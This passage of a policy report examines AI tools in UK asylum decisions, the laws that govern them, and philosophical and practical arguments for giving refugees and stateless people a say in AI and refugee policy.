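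The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the trials independently. But it disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age assessment days before it announced the plan. Two former members told Lighthouse Reports that nobody had consulted them. One of them, the medical statistician Tim Cole, suspected that the Home Office wanted to avoid the committee's criticism.

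### Summaries of interviews and country evidence

Asylum applicants explain in an interview why they fled, and the transcript can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two AI tools meant to reduce the reading. One summarises the transcript. The other answers officials' questions by finding and summarising the government's notes on conditions in the applicant's country. Officials still have to open the full country note, and neither tool recommends a decision.

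| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | May to October 2024, in two phases | October to December 2024 |
| Cases with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases without it | 95 | 214 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Users who would continue with it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved were about a third of the time officials spent reviewing a transcript. If the savings can be added together, which nobody has tested, the two tools would save an hour per case. Over 10,000 cases, that is about a year's work for six full-time officials. The saving is worthwhile, but the pilots did not measure whether applicants got their decisions sooner.

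Technical specialists checked every interview summary before an official saw it, and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation does not report how long this checking took. Only 26 users answered the survey, and 23 per cent of them were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. The summaries lacked references to the transcript, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

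The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions in the samples it reviewed. This is mildly reassuring, but specialists had already checked the summaries, so the finding does not show what would happen without those checks. The numbers were also too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so the 9 per cent figure is probably out of date. But omissions can matter a great deal in an asylum case even if they are rare, because an official may doubt an applicant's whole account over one apparent inconsistency.

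Using AI to summarise interviews with people whose first language isn't English brings further risks of misinterpretation, according to *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a policy paper from the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. The applicant is best placed to spot such a mistake, but SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* notes that applicants are not told when officials use the tools in their cases.

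Open Rights Group says the search tool is now available to all asylum decision-makers. In April 2026, the minister Alex Norris (2026) repeated in *Asylum*, a parliamentary answer, that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. Lawyers whose opinion EIN reports think this misses the point, because both tools write new text for the official to consider rather than simply organising the evidence. They think this may give applicants grounds to challenge a decision.

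### Tucker on statelessness and "citizenship-bias"

All these systems depend on accurate personal records, and the records on stateless people are often wrong or missing. Jason Tucker's 2025 article *Statelessness Studies in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that many online forms ask for a nationality but offer no "stateless" option, because the designer assumed that everyone has a nationality or copied a list of countries from elsewhere. Companies then reuse and resell the software, which spreads the mistake to systems for jobs or travel.

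Tucker's main argument concerns people who have stopped being stateless. When a state grants citizenship to a community that it had long shut out of public services, nobody deletes or corrects the old records. Companies go on selling them, combining them with other data and using them to train AI systems. A system trained on past decisions about who should receive a service may learn that people like these do not receive it. Where the community left no records at all, developers may not think of its members as possible users. Tucker calls this citizenship-bias, by analogy with Caroline Criado-Pérez's work on how medicine for centuries treated the male body as standard and so gathered too little data about women.

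The mechanism is plausible, but Tucker does not document a case of it affecting formerly stateless people. His nearest example is the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the tax authority demanded money back from tens of thousands of people whom an algorithm had flagged as likely fraudsters. Ethnic minorities and people on low incomes suffered disproportionately. The scandal shows that a government can do great harm by acting on biased risk scores, but not that a history of statelessness causes the bias.

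The danger also varies with the type of system. If software looks up whether a person is a citizen, it will give the right answer once an official corrects the register. Software that predicts eligibility from past patterns could stay wrong even after that correction, and a clerk would struggle to see why.

In *We Need to Start Talking About Artificial Intelligence and Statelessness*, Tucker (2025) applies the concern to the UK's age estimates. A stateless child whom officials class as an adult would lose access to lower citizenship application fees, so an error about age could prolong statelessness. He also sees possible benefits. Governments could use AI to find people who may be stateless, and researchers could build early warnings of new statelessness, much as others now forecast refugee movements. He wants UNHCR to take the lead, and criticises current AI governance for centring on states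 and citizens.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed law on these systems, although it does not bind the UK. Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, and point 7 covers migration, asylum and border control. It includes:

- lie detectors and similar tools
- assessments of whether a person poses a security, health or irregular migration risk
- systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of evidence
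- systems that detect or identify people, except those that only verify travel documents

Forecasts of arrivals are not on the list. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their data for bias and allow for human oversight. Public authorities that use such systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights and tell people when they use one to help make a decision about them.

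Jha argues that the Home Office keeps its age tool outside most rules for high-risk AI by calling it merely assistive. That label would be less effective at avoiding such rules under the EU Act, because point 7 expressly covers systems that assist officials. But the Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. The developer of an interview summariser could try to rely on that exemption.

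Under the EU's AI Act, developers must register most high-risk systems in a database that anyone can search. But article 49 puts systems for migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open. The public, including refugee-led organisations, will not be able to look up which of these systems a country uses on asylum-seekers.

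The high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for the uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The 2024 text gave the EU's large border and asylum databases, including Eurodac, until the end of 2030 to make their existing AI components comply with the rules.

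The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its own convention on AI in 2024. The convention covers public authorities, with an exception for national security, and binds only states that ratify it. It has no special rules on migration, but its general duties to protect human rights and prevent discrimination do not depend on citizenship.

None of these laws gives refugees or stateless people an unconditional right to be consulted. The AI Act requires an authority to identify the groups a system is likely to affect, and a non-binding recital suggests involving their representatives. Article 16 of the Council of Europe convention goes a little further by requiring states to consider, "where appropriate", the perspectives of people whose rights may be at stake. Article 35 of the EU's data protection regulation, which the UK kept after Brexit, requires organisations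 to assess high-risk uses of personal data and, again "where appropriate", to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives.

In practice, the authority that wants to use the system is the first to judge whether consultation is appropriate, and outsiders may not be able to check its reasoning. In October 2026, Foxglove, one of the groups that had challenged the visa tool, used its campaign page *Email Shabana Mahmood* to accuse the Home Secretary of refusing to publish the impact assessments for facial age estimation.

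## Do people without a state have a moral claim to a say?

A ministry that introduces an age-estimation tool without consulting any asylum-seekers may wrong them even if it breaks no law. Whether it does depends on what entitles anyone to a say in a decision. The usual answer is citizenship, because citizens govern themselves through their own state. Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish political theorist, explained in the mid-twentieth century what this answer means for people without a state, and much of the later debate starts from her work.

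### Arendt's argument

Hannah Arendt fled Germany in 1933. According to Bunk, an American history website, she had no official nationality for 18 years before she became a US citizen in 1951. That year she published *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. Its ninth chapter, "The Decline of the Nation-State", explains what people lose when they lose their citizenship.

She began with the American and French revolutionaries, who declared rights that belonged to every human being and did not depend on any government. In practice, people expected each country's laws to put these rights into effect. They assumed that everyone was a citizen of somewhere, and that citizens with bad laws could reform them or revolt.

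After the First World War, millions of people in Europe lost their citizenship or their government's protection. They should have been the first to benefit from human rights, since they had no other rights. But human rights proved unenforceable, even in countries whose constitutions were based on them, because no authority considered itself responsible for these people.

Arendt wrote that stateless people had lost their homes, as refugees always had, but that now no country would let them make new ones. They had also lost legal protection everywhere, because protection abroad depends on agreements between governments. During the Second World War, stateless people were worse off than enemy aliens, whose own governments still protected them indirectly through such agreements.

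Arendt wrote that stateless people in a democracy's internment camp might have enough to eat and might speak more freely than the citizens of a dictatorship. But the food was charity, since no law obliged anyone to provide it, and their freedom of opinion was "a fool's freedom, for nothing they think matters anyhow". A convicted criminal was better off in one respect, because his treatment depended on something he had done. Arendt concluded that the most basic thing stateless people had lost was "a place in the world which makes opinions significant and actions effective".

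Part of this is out of date, because the refugee and statelessness conventions, adopted after she wrote, give people rights they can enforce in the courts of many host states. But the conventions do not include a right to vote, and her point about opinions still holds. A refugee could have sent the UN written comments before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An Estonian citizen could have done the same, and could also help vote out the government that represented Estonia at the meeting.

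### The right to have rights

Arendt said that stateless people lacked "a right to have rights", a phrase that DeGooyer and Hunt (2018), in *Nothing but Human*, trace to an article she published in 1949. The phrase uses "right" in two senses. The "rights" at the end are legal rights, such as the right to own property or to appeal against a decision, which a particular state grants and its officials have a duty to respect. The "right" at the beginning is a moral claim to belong to some community that grants legal rights. It cannot be a legal right of the same kind, because the people who need it have no community whose courts would enforce it.

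It is hard to say who has the duty to guarantee this right. Arendt thought that humanity itself ought to, but doubted that it could while international law rested on agreements between sovereign states. She did not trust a world government to do it either, because a well-organised humanity might one day decide by majority vote that it would be better off without some of its members.

The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib argues that membership of a political community is a human right, which existing states have a duty to respect. States may set their own conditions for citizenship within the limits of human rights law, but they may not strip people of citizenship or permanently bar them from it. In *Is There a Human Right to Democracy?* she also proposes a broader version of Arendt's idea, in which every person has a claim to be recognized and protected as a legal person by the world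 community.

On Benhabib's view, people shut out of a decision should be admitted as members, which gives them a say in every decision their new state makes. This suits a stateless person who has spent her whole life in Côte d'Ivoire, but most refugees have little prospect of membership because host states naturalise so few of them. Some refugees also do not want it. Arendt records that Jewish refugees in an Italian camp after the war unanimously turned down Italian citizenship, and that refugee groups usually demanded rights as Poles, Jews or Germans rather than as human beings. Benhabib's broader version, recognition as a legal person, would cover people who refuse citizenship, but it gives them access to a court and not necessarily a part in making the rules.

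### Acting without waiting for membership

The French philosopher Jacques Rancière thinks Arendt's argument traps people without rights outside politics. In his reconstruction of it in *Who Is the Subject of the Rights of Man?* (2004), human rights belong either to people with no political standing, for whom they are worthless, or to citizens, who already have rights. He rejects this choice because when a state declares that everyone is born free and equal, anyone can quote the declaration against it.

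Rancière's example is Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they could also go to the assembly. The lawmakers held that women belonged to private life, yet the courts sentenced them to death as political enemies. De Gouges used this contradiction to claim a right that the constitution denied her. Rancière says that people in refugee camps can do the same, and that some of them always do.

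Rancière also hears contempt in Arendt's remark that nobody even wanted to oppress the rightless. That seems unfair to a writer who had been stateless herself, though he is right that governments did want to oppress such people and passed laws to do so. The book chapter *From the “Right to Have Rights” to the “Critique of Humanitarian Reason”* argues more broadly that Rancière misreads Arendt and that much of what he says about enacting rights fits her own view of political action.

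Ayten Gündoğdu develops a reading of this kind in *Rightlessness in an Age of Rights* (2015). One of her main examples is the *sans-papiers*, undocumented migrants in France who occupied churches in 1996 and publicly demanded legal status. They made these demands as equals of the people they addressed, although they had no recognised standing to do so. Gündoğdu argues that people create a right to have rights by claiming it together before any law grants it.

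If Rancière and Gündoğdu are right, people shut out of a decision about AI can take part without being invited. Refugees who publish their own evidence about an age-estimation tool are already taking part in politics, and the ministry owes them a reply, though it may not give one. Rancière concedes that the lawmakers of the Revolution could not hear de Gouges's argument. They sent her to the guillotine in 1793, and French women did not vote until 1945. Public protest is also riskier for someone whom the state can detain or deport. Neither writer offers a rule for how much say an excluded group should have, or in which decisions.

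### Including everyone affected

The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the all-affected principle its best-known modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, describe how later writers have extended it to companies, charities and other organisations. They also include forms of influence other than voting, such as a right to speak and a duty on the decision-maker to review the effects on people's interests.

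In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that the principle of giving a say to everyone a decision affects is circular. Suppose a ministry is choosing between a voice test and a face test for asylum-seekers. The face test would misjudge some people, but they are affected only if the ministry chooses it, and that may depend on whether they have a vote. Goodin's solution was to include everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible question, which means virtually everyone in the world, on every decision. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) later argued that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who could vote, though there should still be limits on what people could vote about.

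Nationality doesn't matter under this principle, which is a clear gain for stateless people. The gain might be small in practice, because displaced and stateless people would be a tiny share of a worldwide electorate. Anna Stilz, a critic of the principle whose chapter Fung and Gray summarise, warns that a minority may lack the votes to defend its interests.

Weighted votes would help small groups with a lot at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose that power be proportional to people's stakes in a decision. Refugees would then have more power over asylum rules than most citizens do. But someone has to measure the stakes, and whoever does gains much of the power. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare this proposal with one that gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they choose. A refugee could then use most of hers on asylum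 policy, and nobody would have to measure her stakes.

David Miller, a British political philosopher, doubts that having an interest in a decision gives someone a right to take part in it. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller (2020) gives the example of a job applicant, who may have more at stake than anyone on the selection committee but has no right to join it. The committee owes her fair consideration. In general, he argues, people can demand that decision-makers give their interests due weight. They can also demand a chance to state those interests directly in only some cases, and a share in the decision in even fewer.

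### Including everyone subjected

Miller thinks the all-subjected principle explains those few cases better. It gives a say to everyone whom a decision-maker governs through binding rules. Such rules give people some options in life and take away others, and a person with no say in them risks being dominated. Philosophers disagree about whether "subjected" means having a legal duty to obey or facing force for disobedience. The two usually go together, but a state may claim authority over people it cannot coerce.

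The principle can also include many people outside a state, though it looks narrower than its rival. Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a state's border controls threaten both foreigners and citizens with force, so the state owes both groups a say in them. Goodin has added that many states outlaw terrorism and drug trafficking anywhere in the world, which formally subjects almost everyone to several states' laws. Miller replies that a threat which will probably never affect someone's life is not subjection in the relevant sense, and that states should stop making laws that apply so widely.

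The American philosopher Nancy Fraser extended the principle differently in *Scales of Justice* (2008). In her version, people can be subject to any institution that makes enforceable rules for a large part of social life, including international institutions such as the World Trade Organization.

Even Miller's narrow reading covers most refugees and stateless people in relation to the state where they live. The host state decides by law where they may work and often where they may live, and it can detain or remove them. Many live under its laws for well over a decade.

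### The defence of bounded self-government

Both principles lead to an infinite regress. If people vote on who may vote, somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote, and so on. Abizadeh concludes that a democratic people is in principle unbounded. In *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012), he argues that theories of self-rule refer back to the people over whom a state exercises power, and so cannot settle who those people are. Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, replies that this would leave legitimacy permanently open to question, and that a state needs to justify itself only to its own citizens. Taken alone, this answer is inadequate because a state could strip a minority of citizenship and then owe a justification only to its remaining citizens.

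Sarah Song, an American political theorist, makes a better case for boundaries in a 2012 article, *The boundary problem in democratic theory*. She argues that democracy requires political equality, and that states have so far been the main way to secure it. States enforce rights, their citizens have learned to trust one another enough to accept losing a vote, and their representatives know whom they answer to. If every decision had its own electorate, people would spend most of their effort disputing who belonged to it. Miller adds that each member of a stable group that makes many decisions has a fair chance of winning some of the time.

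These are strong objections to a worldwide electorate, but they do not justify excluding people who have lived in a country for decades. A stateless family that has always lived in Thailand belongs to the stable population that Song and Miller want to protect. Song accepts that both principles support votes for non-citizens living in a state's territory, provided that existing citizens remain political equals. Carens (2024) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*. He thinks justice requires that settled immigrants have access to citizenship, and that citizenship should include a vote.

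The defence is weak where Song turns to people outside the territory. She discusses three ways to hear them without giving them equal votes. Miller proposes letting a foreign state's representatives speak in a legislature whose decisions affect that state's citizens. The second option is for pairs of countries to exchange seats in their parliaments, and the third is to bring together a random sample of citizens from the countries concerned. All three depend on outsiders having a state. Under Miller's scheme, Myanmar's representatives would speak for the Rohingya. Anyone who defends bounded democracy by promising outsiders a voice through their own governments still needs another channel for people whose government persecutes or disowns them.

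### An asylum-screening tool

Suppose a ministry wants software that sorts asylum claims by how closely officials should examine them. The ministry has to decide what data the software uses and how many wrongly flagged applicants it will tolerate. An applicant flagged by mistake might face a harsher interview and then a refusal, which the state can enforce by detaining and deporting her.

Both principles give the asylum applicant a claim to a say. The ministry's screening tool affects her interests more than almost anyone's, and it is part of a procedure that the state imposes on her by force. The all-affected principle also includes her relatives abroad, the officials who use the tool, and taxpayers. The all-subjected principle, applied to this tool alone, includes applicants and hardly anyone else, since the ministry will never screen its own citizens. Citizens would then have no claim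 to a say in their country's asylum procedure, which few people would accept. The sensible reply is that citizens are subject to the state's laws as a whole and pay for its institutions. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* notes that the all-affected principle can also exclude people as well as include them.

Miller's comparison with a job applicant shows that an asylum-seeker should not sit on the panel that decides her own claim, but it leaves open whether refugees should help to design the procedure, which is a separate decision. A job applicant who is a citizen can vote for the legislators who make employment law, and so has an indirect say in how employers may choose between candidates. The asylum-seeker has no such say in the rules for asylum.

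An equal vote on the procedure would still be hard to arrange. Most of the people the tool will screen have not arrived yet, and some have not had to flee. Those already in the country may have different interests from those who come later. For instance, they might prefer a quick but careless tool if it would clear the present backlog. Applicants might also favour whichever version approved the most claims, including unfounded ones. These are reasons against letting applicants decide by vote, but a ministry could ask people who have been through the procedure where it goes wrong.

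### The rules of a worldwide assistant

Suppose a company is revising the rules for a general-purpose AI assistant that people use in almost every country. One rule governs how readily the assistant gives legal advice. A cautious rule does little harm to someone who can pay a lawyer, but an asylum-seeker in Libya may have nobody else to ask. Another rule covers disputed facts, such as whether a Rohingya woman is a national of Myanmar.

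The all-affected principle gives nearly everyone a claim in this case, including users, people whom the assistant describes to others, and people who depend on someone else's use of it. Refugees and stateless people have a claim, but so do billions of others, so any special claim must rest on their higher stakes in particular rules. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues from the same principle that every individual and community affected by AI systems is entitled to help govern them, partly because AI now influences access to loans, political information and university places. At one point, the paper slips from the people whom decisions affect to what "citizens" must be able to discuss. The word probably refers to the public in general, but an institution that took it literally would exclude stateless people.

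The all-subjected principle supports a weaker claim to a say. The company cannot detain anyone, and a dissatisfied user can often switch to another assistant, so on Miller's narrow reading probably nobody is subject to its rules in the relevant sense. Fraser's version might apply to a company whose rules people cannot practically avoid, as when an aid agency makes one assistant the only way to report a missing payment. If a ministry uses the assistant to summarise asylum interviews, the company's rules about uncertain testimony also become part of a coercive procedure, though the state still applies the force.

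| | Asylum-screening tool | Worldwide assistant |
|---|---|---|
| All-affected principle | Applicants, their relatives, officials, taxpayers | Almost everyone, with higher stakes for some people in some rules |
| All-subjected principle | Applicants, and citizens as subjects of the law as a whole | Nobody on a narrow reading; people who cannot avoid the assistant on a wider one |
| Claim to a hearing | Strong on both principles | Strong for rules with unusually high stakes, mainly on the all-affected principle |
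| Claim to an equal vote | Strong for long-term residents voting on the state's laws, weak for a separate vote on the tool | Weak |

Miller admits that subjection does not explain every claim to take part. If a residents' association plans to plant trees and repaint buildings, he thinks any local resident should be able to join in, even though the association coerces nobody. The assistant is a similar case on a vastly larger scale. Miller also argues that a decision-maker can sometimes correct an imbalance by deciding less rather than consulting more people. A company could do this by letting local organisations adapt some of its rules, but someone would have to check that a hostile government was not making the changes.

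Terry Macdonald, in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, argues that the form of inclusion should vary by institution. She has in mind companies with global supply chains, such as mining companies. According to Fung and Gray, she thinks people living near such operations are entitled to bypass their governments and take part directly in regulating the companies, because those governments often answer more to the companies than to their citizens. The argument is stronger for people whose government has disowned them, although an AI company's influence on them is usually harder to trace than a mine's.

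### Why a hearing is easier to justify than a vote

An equal vote requires a definite list of voters, a reason to give each the same weight, and agreement that the result will bind everyone. All three are in dispute for the worldwide assistant, and even for the screening tool it is hard to settle the list. A hearing requires much less. A ministry that listens to 50 people loses only a few hours if five of them turn out to have little at stake. But if those five can vote, they might decide the outcome at the expense of people with far more to lose.

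Sceptics of extending the vote, such as Miller, also agree that decision-makers must give due consideration to the interests they affect, and a claim to a hearing rests on this premise. Miller would add that decision-makers can often consider those interests without asking the people affected, for example through a careful study or by consulting an expert. That may be good enough for most citizens, because they can vote against a government that misjudges their interests. Refugees and stateless people usually cannot, and the officials who study their interests may also be under pressure to reduce their numbers. A direct hearing therefore matters more for them than for people who already have a vote.

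The claim to a say is strongest when a decision could do serious harm, the people at risk have no other representative, and they know something the decision-maker does not. A screening tool will usually meet all three conditions. For an AI assistant, rules on legal advice or disputed nationality probably meet them, while a rule about its tone of voice does not.

A hearing doesn't guarantee that people's opinions count. Song warns that powerful states may treat external representatives as tokens, and Arendt describes people in internment camps who were free to speak but whose opinions didn't matter. For opinions to count, decision-makers have to give reasons when they reject them and listen again when they change the rules. A ministry can do both without giving anyone a vote or citizenship.

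## What have states promised on refugee participation, and what have they delivered?

No treaty gives displaced and stateless adults a general right to be heard in decisions that affect them. Since 2018 governments have instead made non-binding promises, mostly at large meetings in Geneva, and these concern refugee policy rather than AI. Governments have kept some of the promises. Many more refugees attend the meetings than in 2019, but it is harder to tell whether they change anything.

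### What binding law leaves out

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives most of its rights to everyone in a state's territory. Under it, refugees have much the same rights to speak, publish and assemble as citizens. However, Article 25 gives the right to vote and take part in public affairs only to citizens.

A Syrian refugee in Germany keeps her article 25 rights against Syria. She could rely on them in Syrian elections and referendums, as the commentary to the *Jakarta Declaration on the Right to Participate* (2025) points out, but they don't give her a say in German asylum policy. A stateless person cannot use article 25 against any government, because no government counts him as a citizen.

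Some other groups have explicit rights to be heard, regardless of citizenship. Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them, and requires states to give those views due weight. Article 4(3) of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to consult disabled people closely, through their own organisations, on laws and policies that concern them. A 2007 UN declaration gives Indigenous peoples similar rights, although a declaration is weaker than a treaty. Displaced and stateless members of these groups have the same rights as other members.

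A ministry that buys a voice test for asylum-seekers may have to consult disability organisations about applicants with speech impairments, but it has no duty to consult refugee organisations about other applicants. A stateless girl of 17 has a treaty right to be heard about an age-estimation tool, but she loses that right when she turns 18. If the tool wrongly classes her as an adult, officials will treat her as if she no longer has it.

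Displaced adults have some narrower rights. An asylum-seeker can expect a hearing in her own case, and refugees may decide for themselves whether to go home. UN experts have also interpreted some economic and social rights, such as the right to health, as including a duty to involve the people affected. Together, these rights do not give displaced people a general right to help design the procedures that decide their cases.

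UN officials sometimes write as though refugees already had a legal right to participate. UNHCR's *Meaningful Refugee Participation in Practice* (2026), which summarises a discussion held in Geneva in December 2025, calls participation "both a fundamental right and a strategic necessity". This is defensible as a moral claim, but panellists at the same discussion recommended new legal frameworks to guarantee participation as a right, which suggests that existing law does not guarantee it.

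### The Global Compact on Refugees and its pledges

The UN General Assembly affirmed the Global Compact on Refugees in December 2018. Paragraph 34 says responses work best when they "actively and meaningfully engage those they are intended to protect and assist". States and others are to support consultation with refugees wherever possible and explore how best to include them in important forums. Paragraph 106 adds that refugees should be helped to take part in the Global Refugee Forum, the main meeting under the Compact.

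The Compact is not a treaty, so it binds no one, and it relies on voluntary contributions. Its wording is also loose enough that a government could explore how to include refugees, do nothing more, and claim to have kept its word. Paragraph 34 recommends participation because it makes policy more effective, which gives a government already happy with its policy little reason to consult refugees.

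UNHCR and Switzerland host the Global Refugee Forum every four years. Governments, aid organisations, companies and others choose what to pledge there, which may be money, resettlement places or a change in policy. UNHCR groups related pledges into themed "multi-stakeholder pledges" and collects progress updates. A smaller meeting reviews progress halfway between Forums. A government that breaks a pledge may be embarrassed, but nobody can take it to court.

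One of these themes, meaningful refugee participation, brings together 102 pledges from 37 governments, UN bodies, refugee-led organisations and others, according to UNHCR's *Towards Influence* (2026). The pledges vary in quality. *We Were Seen, but Were We Heard?* (2024), an assessment by the refugee-led organisation Refugees Seeking Equal Access at the Table (R-SEAT), found substantive commitments from nine states at the 2023 Forum. Australia and Canada promised to strengthen their refugee advisory boards, and Brazil, Germany and Switzerland promised to set up their own advisory bodies. The pledges from Cameroon and Ethiopia were about including refugees in national programmes in general.

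Germany kept its promise and now has a Refugee Advisory Board. One of its members, Majdi Laktinah, joined the German delegation at the December 2025 review. Switzerland also brought a refugee adviser, but UNHCR does not list it among the states that chose theirs through a national advisory body. Brazil shared its speaking time with a refugee adviser in 2023 but did not bring one in 2025.

UNHCR now lets pledging organisations report whether displaced or stateless people took part meaningfully in carrying out their pledge. By March 2026, 510 organisations had reported such participation, in 940 updates. This figure is weak evidence because each organisation judges its own record. Najeeba Wazefadost of the Asia Pacific Network of Refugees, which helps lead the participation pledge, told a preparatory meeting in June 2025 that pledging organisations had an uneven understanding of meaningful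 participation.

### How many refugees attend

The number of displaced and stateless people at these meetings has risen a great deal since 2019. UNHCR gives these figures:

| Meeting | Displaced and stateless participants | All participants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, 2019 | About 70 | 3,000 | 2% |
| Progress review, 2021 (partly online) | 77 | 1,800 | 4% |
| Forum, 2023 | 328 | 4,200 | 8% |
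| Progress review, December 2025 | 260 | 1,486 | 17.5% |

R-SEAT's *Participation for Purpose* (2026) notes that the share of participants who were displaced or stateless more than doubled between the 2023 Forum and the 2025 review. Their number fell by a fifth. The share rose because the review was a much smaller meeting, with about two-thirds fewer other participants. Comparing forums with forums and reviews with reviews is fairer, and both comparisons show large growth. The share may well drop at the next Forum in 2027 even if more refugees attend than in 2023.

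Attendance also depends on money and visas. Switzerland and the United Kingdom paid for UNHCR to sponsor 127 people to attend the 2025 review, most of them displaced or stateless. Another 70 displaced or stateless people registered but did not attend, some because of problems with visas or travel documents. Nobody has published how many were refused a visa.

Including refugees in government delegations matters more than how many attend overall, because delegations have access to other governments. Only Canada's delegation included a refugee adviser in 2019. In 2023, 14 states had refugees in their delegations, mostly as advisers, and UNHCR encouraged more governments to do the same for 2025. Seven states then brought an adviser: Australia, Canada, Germany, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The fall from 14 to seven overstates the decline because the 2023 figure includes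 refugees in other roles. Government delegations in 2025 included 23 people who had experienced displacement or statelessness, but only seven were refugee advisers.

None of the seven states is in Africa, Asia or Latin America, where most refugees live. The United States had a refugee adviser in 2023. It was not on the list in 2025, although its refugee advisory board helped train other participants. A government can bring an adviser to one meeting and not the next, so these advisers attend only by invitation.

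### What they could influence

R-SEAT is well placed to judge the 2023 Forum, but it is not neutral. It trained participants, sponsored some of them, helped run a refugee-led venue nearby and sits on UNHCR's advisory board of organisations led by displaced and stateless people. Its assessment draws mainly on its own involvement and on interviews, including with nine refugee advisers and nine of the 70 refugee experts UNHCR invited after an open call. Those nine experts rated their experience 7.8 out of 10 on average, so the assessment's criticisms do not come from people who thought the Forum was a waste of time.

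The main criticism is that refugees had a larger role in speaking than in making decisions. They helped work on 21 of the 43 multi-stakeholder pledges, but R-SEAT found that the great majority of the 1,600 individual pledges were drawn up without them. Refugees announced many of the multi-stakeholder pledges from the main stage. The assessment reports the number inconsistently, as 17 of 40 and as about 53 per cent, and does not establish how much the speakers had helped to write the pledges they announced.

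One exception was the Community Technology Empowerment Network, a refugee-led organisation in Uganda, which helped develop a pledge on internet access for refugees. Its director then spoke on the panel and announced the pledge.

Organisers controlled the discussion closely. At one event, participants submitted questions through an app and voted for those they wanted answered. The top question, with ten votes, was about including LGBTIQ+ refugees in national systems. The moderators marked it as answered without reading it out. At an orientation session, UNHCR staff urged refugee participants not to be "political", which some of them found strange at a meeting about people who had fled political decisions.

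There was also little follow-up. Most of the experts R-SEAT interviewed did not know whether they would have a role in carrying out the pledges. One refugee leader who had worked hard on drafting a pledge had heard nothing about the next steps.

UNHCR responded to some of this before the review in December 2025. About 35 of the 70 experts returned, and refugee-led organisations joined two online consultations on the programme in July. The participants' top five themes all appeared in the final programme, so they did influence it, although they had chosen from a preliminary list that UNHCR supplied. The five themes, none of which was about AI, were pledges, support platforms, regional institutions, economic inclusion and inclusion in national systems.

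At the review, every side event had at least one displaced or stateless speaker, and the plenary podium had as many displaced or stateless speakers as government speakers. Nour Jarrouj, a Syrian refugee, read out the Global Refugee Statement, which 59 organisations led by displaced and stateless people had endorsed. It included the sentence "Consultation without decision-making power is not meaningful participation." The statement, as published by UNHCR (2025), also notes that millions of refugees and stateless people still have no documents or legal identity.

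R-SEAT concluded that refugees' attendance had grown more than their influence. Its second report draws partly on 18 interviews, mostly with people in East Africa and Latin America, and R-SEAT describes the findings as indicative. Panels consisted largely of short prepared statements, with little or no time for questions. Interviewees found the pledge system opaque and struggled to get meetings with governments and foundations. One member of an advisory body asked UNHCR staff for introductions to government representatives but received none.

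In its own account, UNHCR relies mainly on information that participants and organisations reported about themselves, and it treats attendance and access as foundations for influence rather than proof of it. Participants who answered its survey said they were most involved in preparations at the global level and least involved at the national level.

That last finding matters most for AI, because national ministries choose and buy the software they use on asylum-seekers. The United Kingdom helped pay for refugees to attend the review and brought a refugee adviser, who spoke there about education. A director from its foreign ministry described the country's progress on refugee participation. But a different ministry, the Home Office, is testing facial age estimation, and a place on a delegation in Geneva doesn't give anyone a role in that decision.

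Latin American governments made a stronger regional promise in the 2024 Chile Declaration, which recognised the participation of refugees, displaced and stateless people as indispensable to effective policies that concern them, from design to evaluation. A network of over 200 organisations led by displaced and stateless people has pledged to monitor how governments carry out the accompanying ten-year plan. In eastern Africa, the regional body IGAD also set up a Refugee Engagement Forum in 2024, and the forum has helped review progress on the 2023 pledges. Both are more promising than one-off invitations because they can outlast a single meeting, but they are too new for anyone to know whether governments will act on what they hear.

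### How stateless people fare

Paragraph 34 of the Compact is usually quoted in support of both refugees and stateless people, but refugees are much more visible at the meetings. UNHCR counted the organisations at the 2025 review, grouped by who leads them. The last column of the table shows the population figures for the end of 2025 divided by the number of representatives.

| Organisations led by | Organisations | Representatives | People per representative |
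|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees | 60 | 109 | About 380,000 |
| Internally displaced people | 8 | 8 | About 8.6 million |
| Stateless people | 6 | 9 | 500,000 as reported, or 1.7 million if there are 15 million stateless people |

Only nine stateless representatives attended the meeting of nearly 1,500 people. Relative to their reported populations, though, stateless people were represented almost as well as refugees, and internally displaced people far worse than either. This comparison is rough because an organisation of Rohingya refugees could be counted in two rows, and displaced people also attended as individuals. Still, most displaced people never cross a border, so a process built around refugees largely leaves them out.

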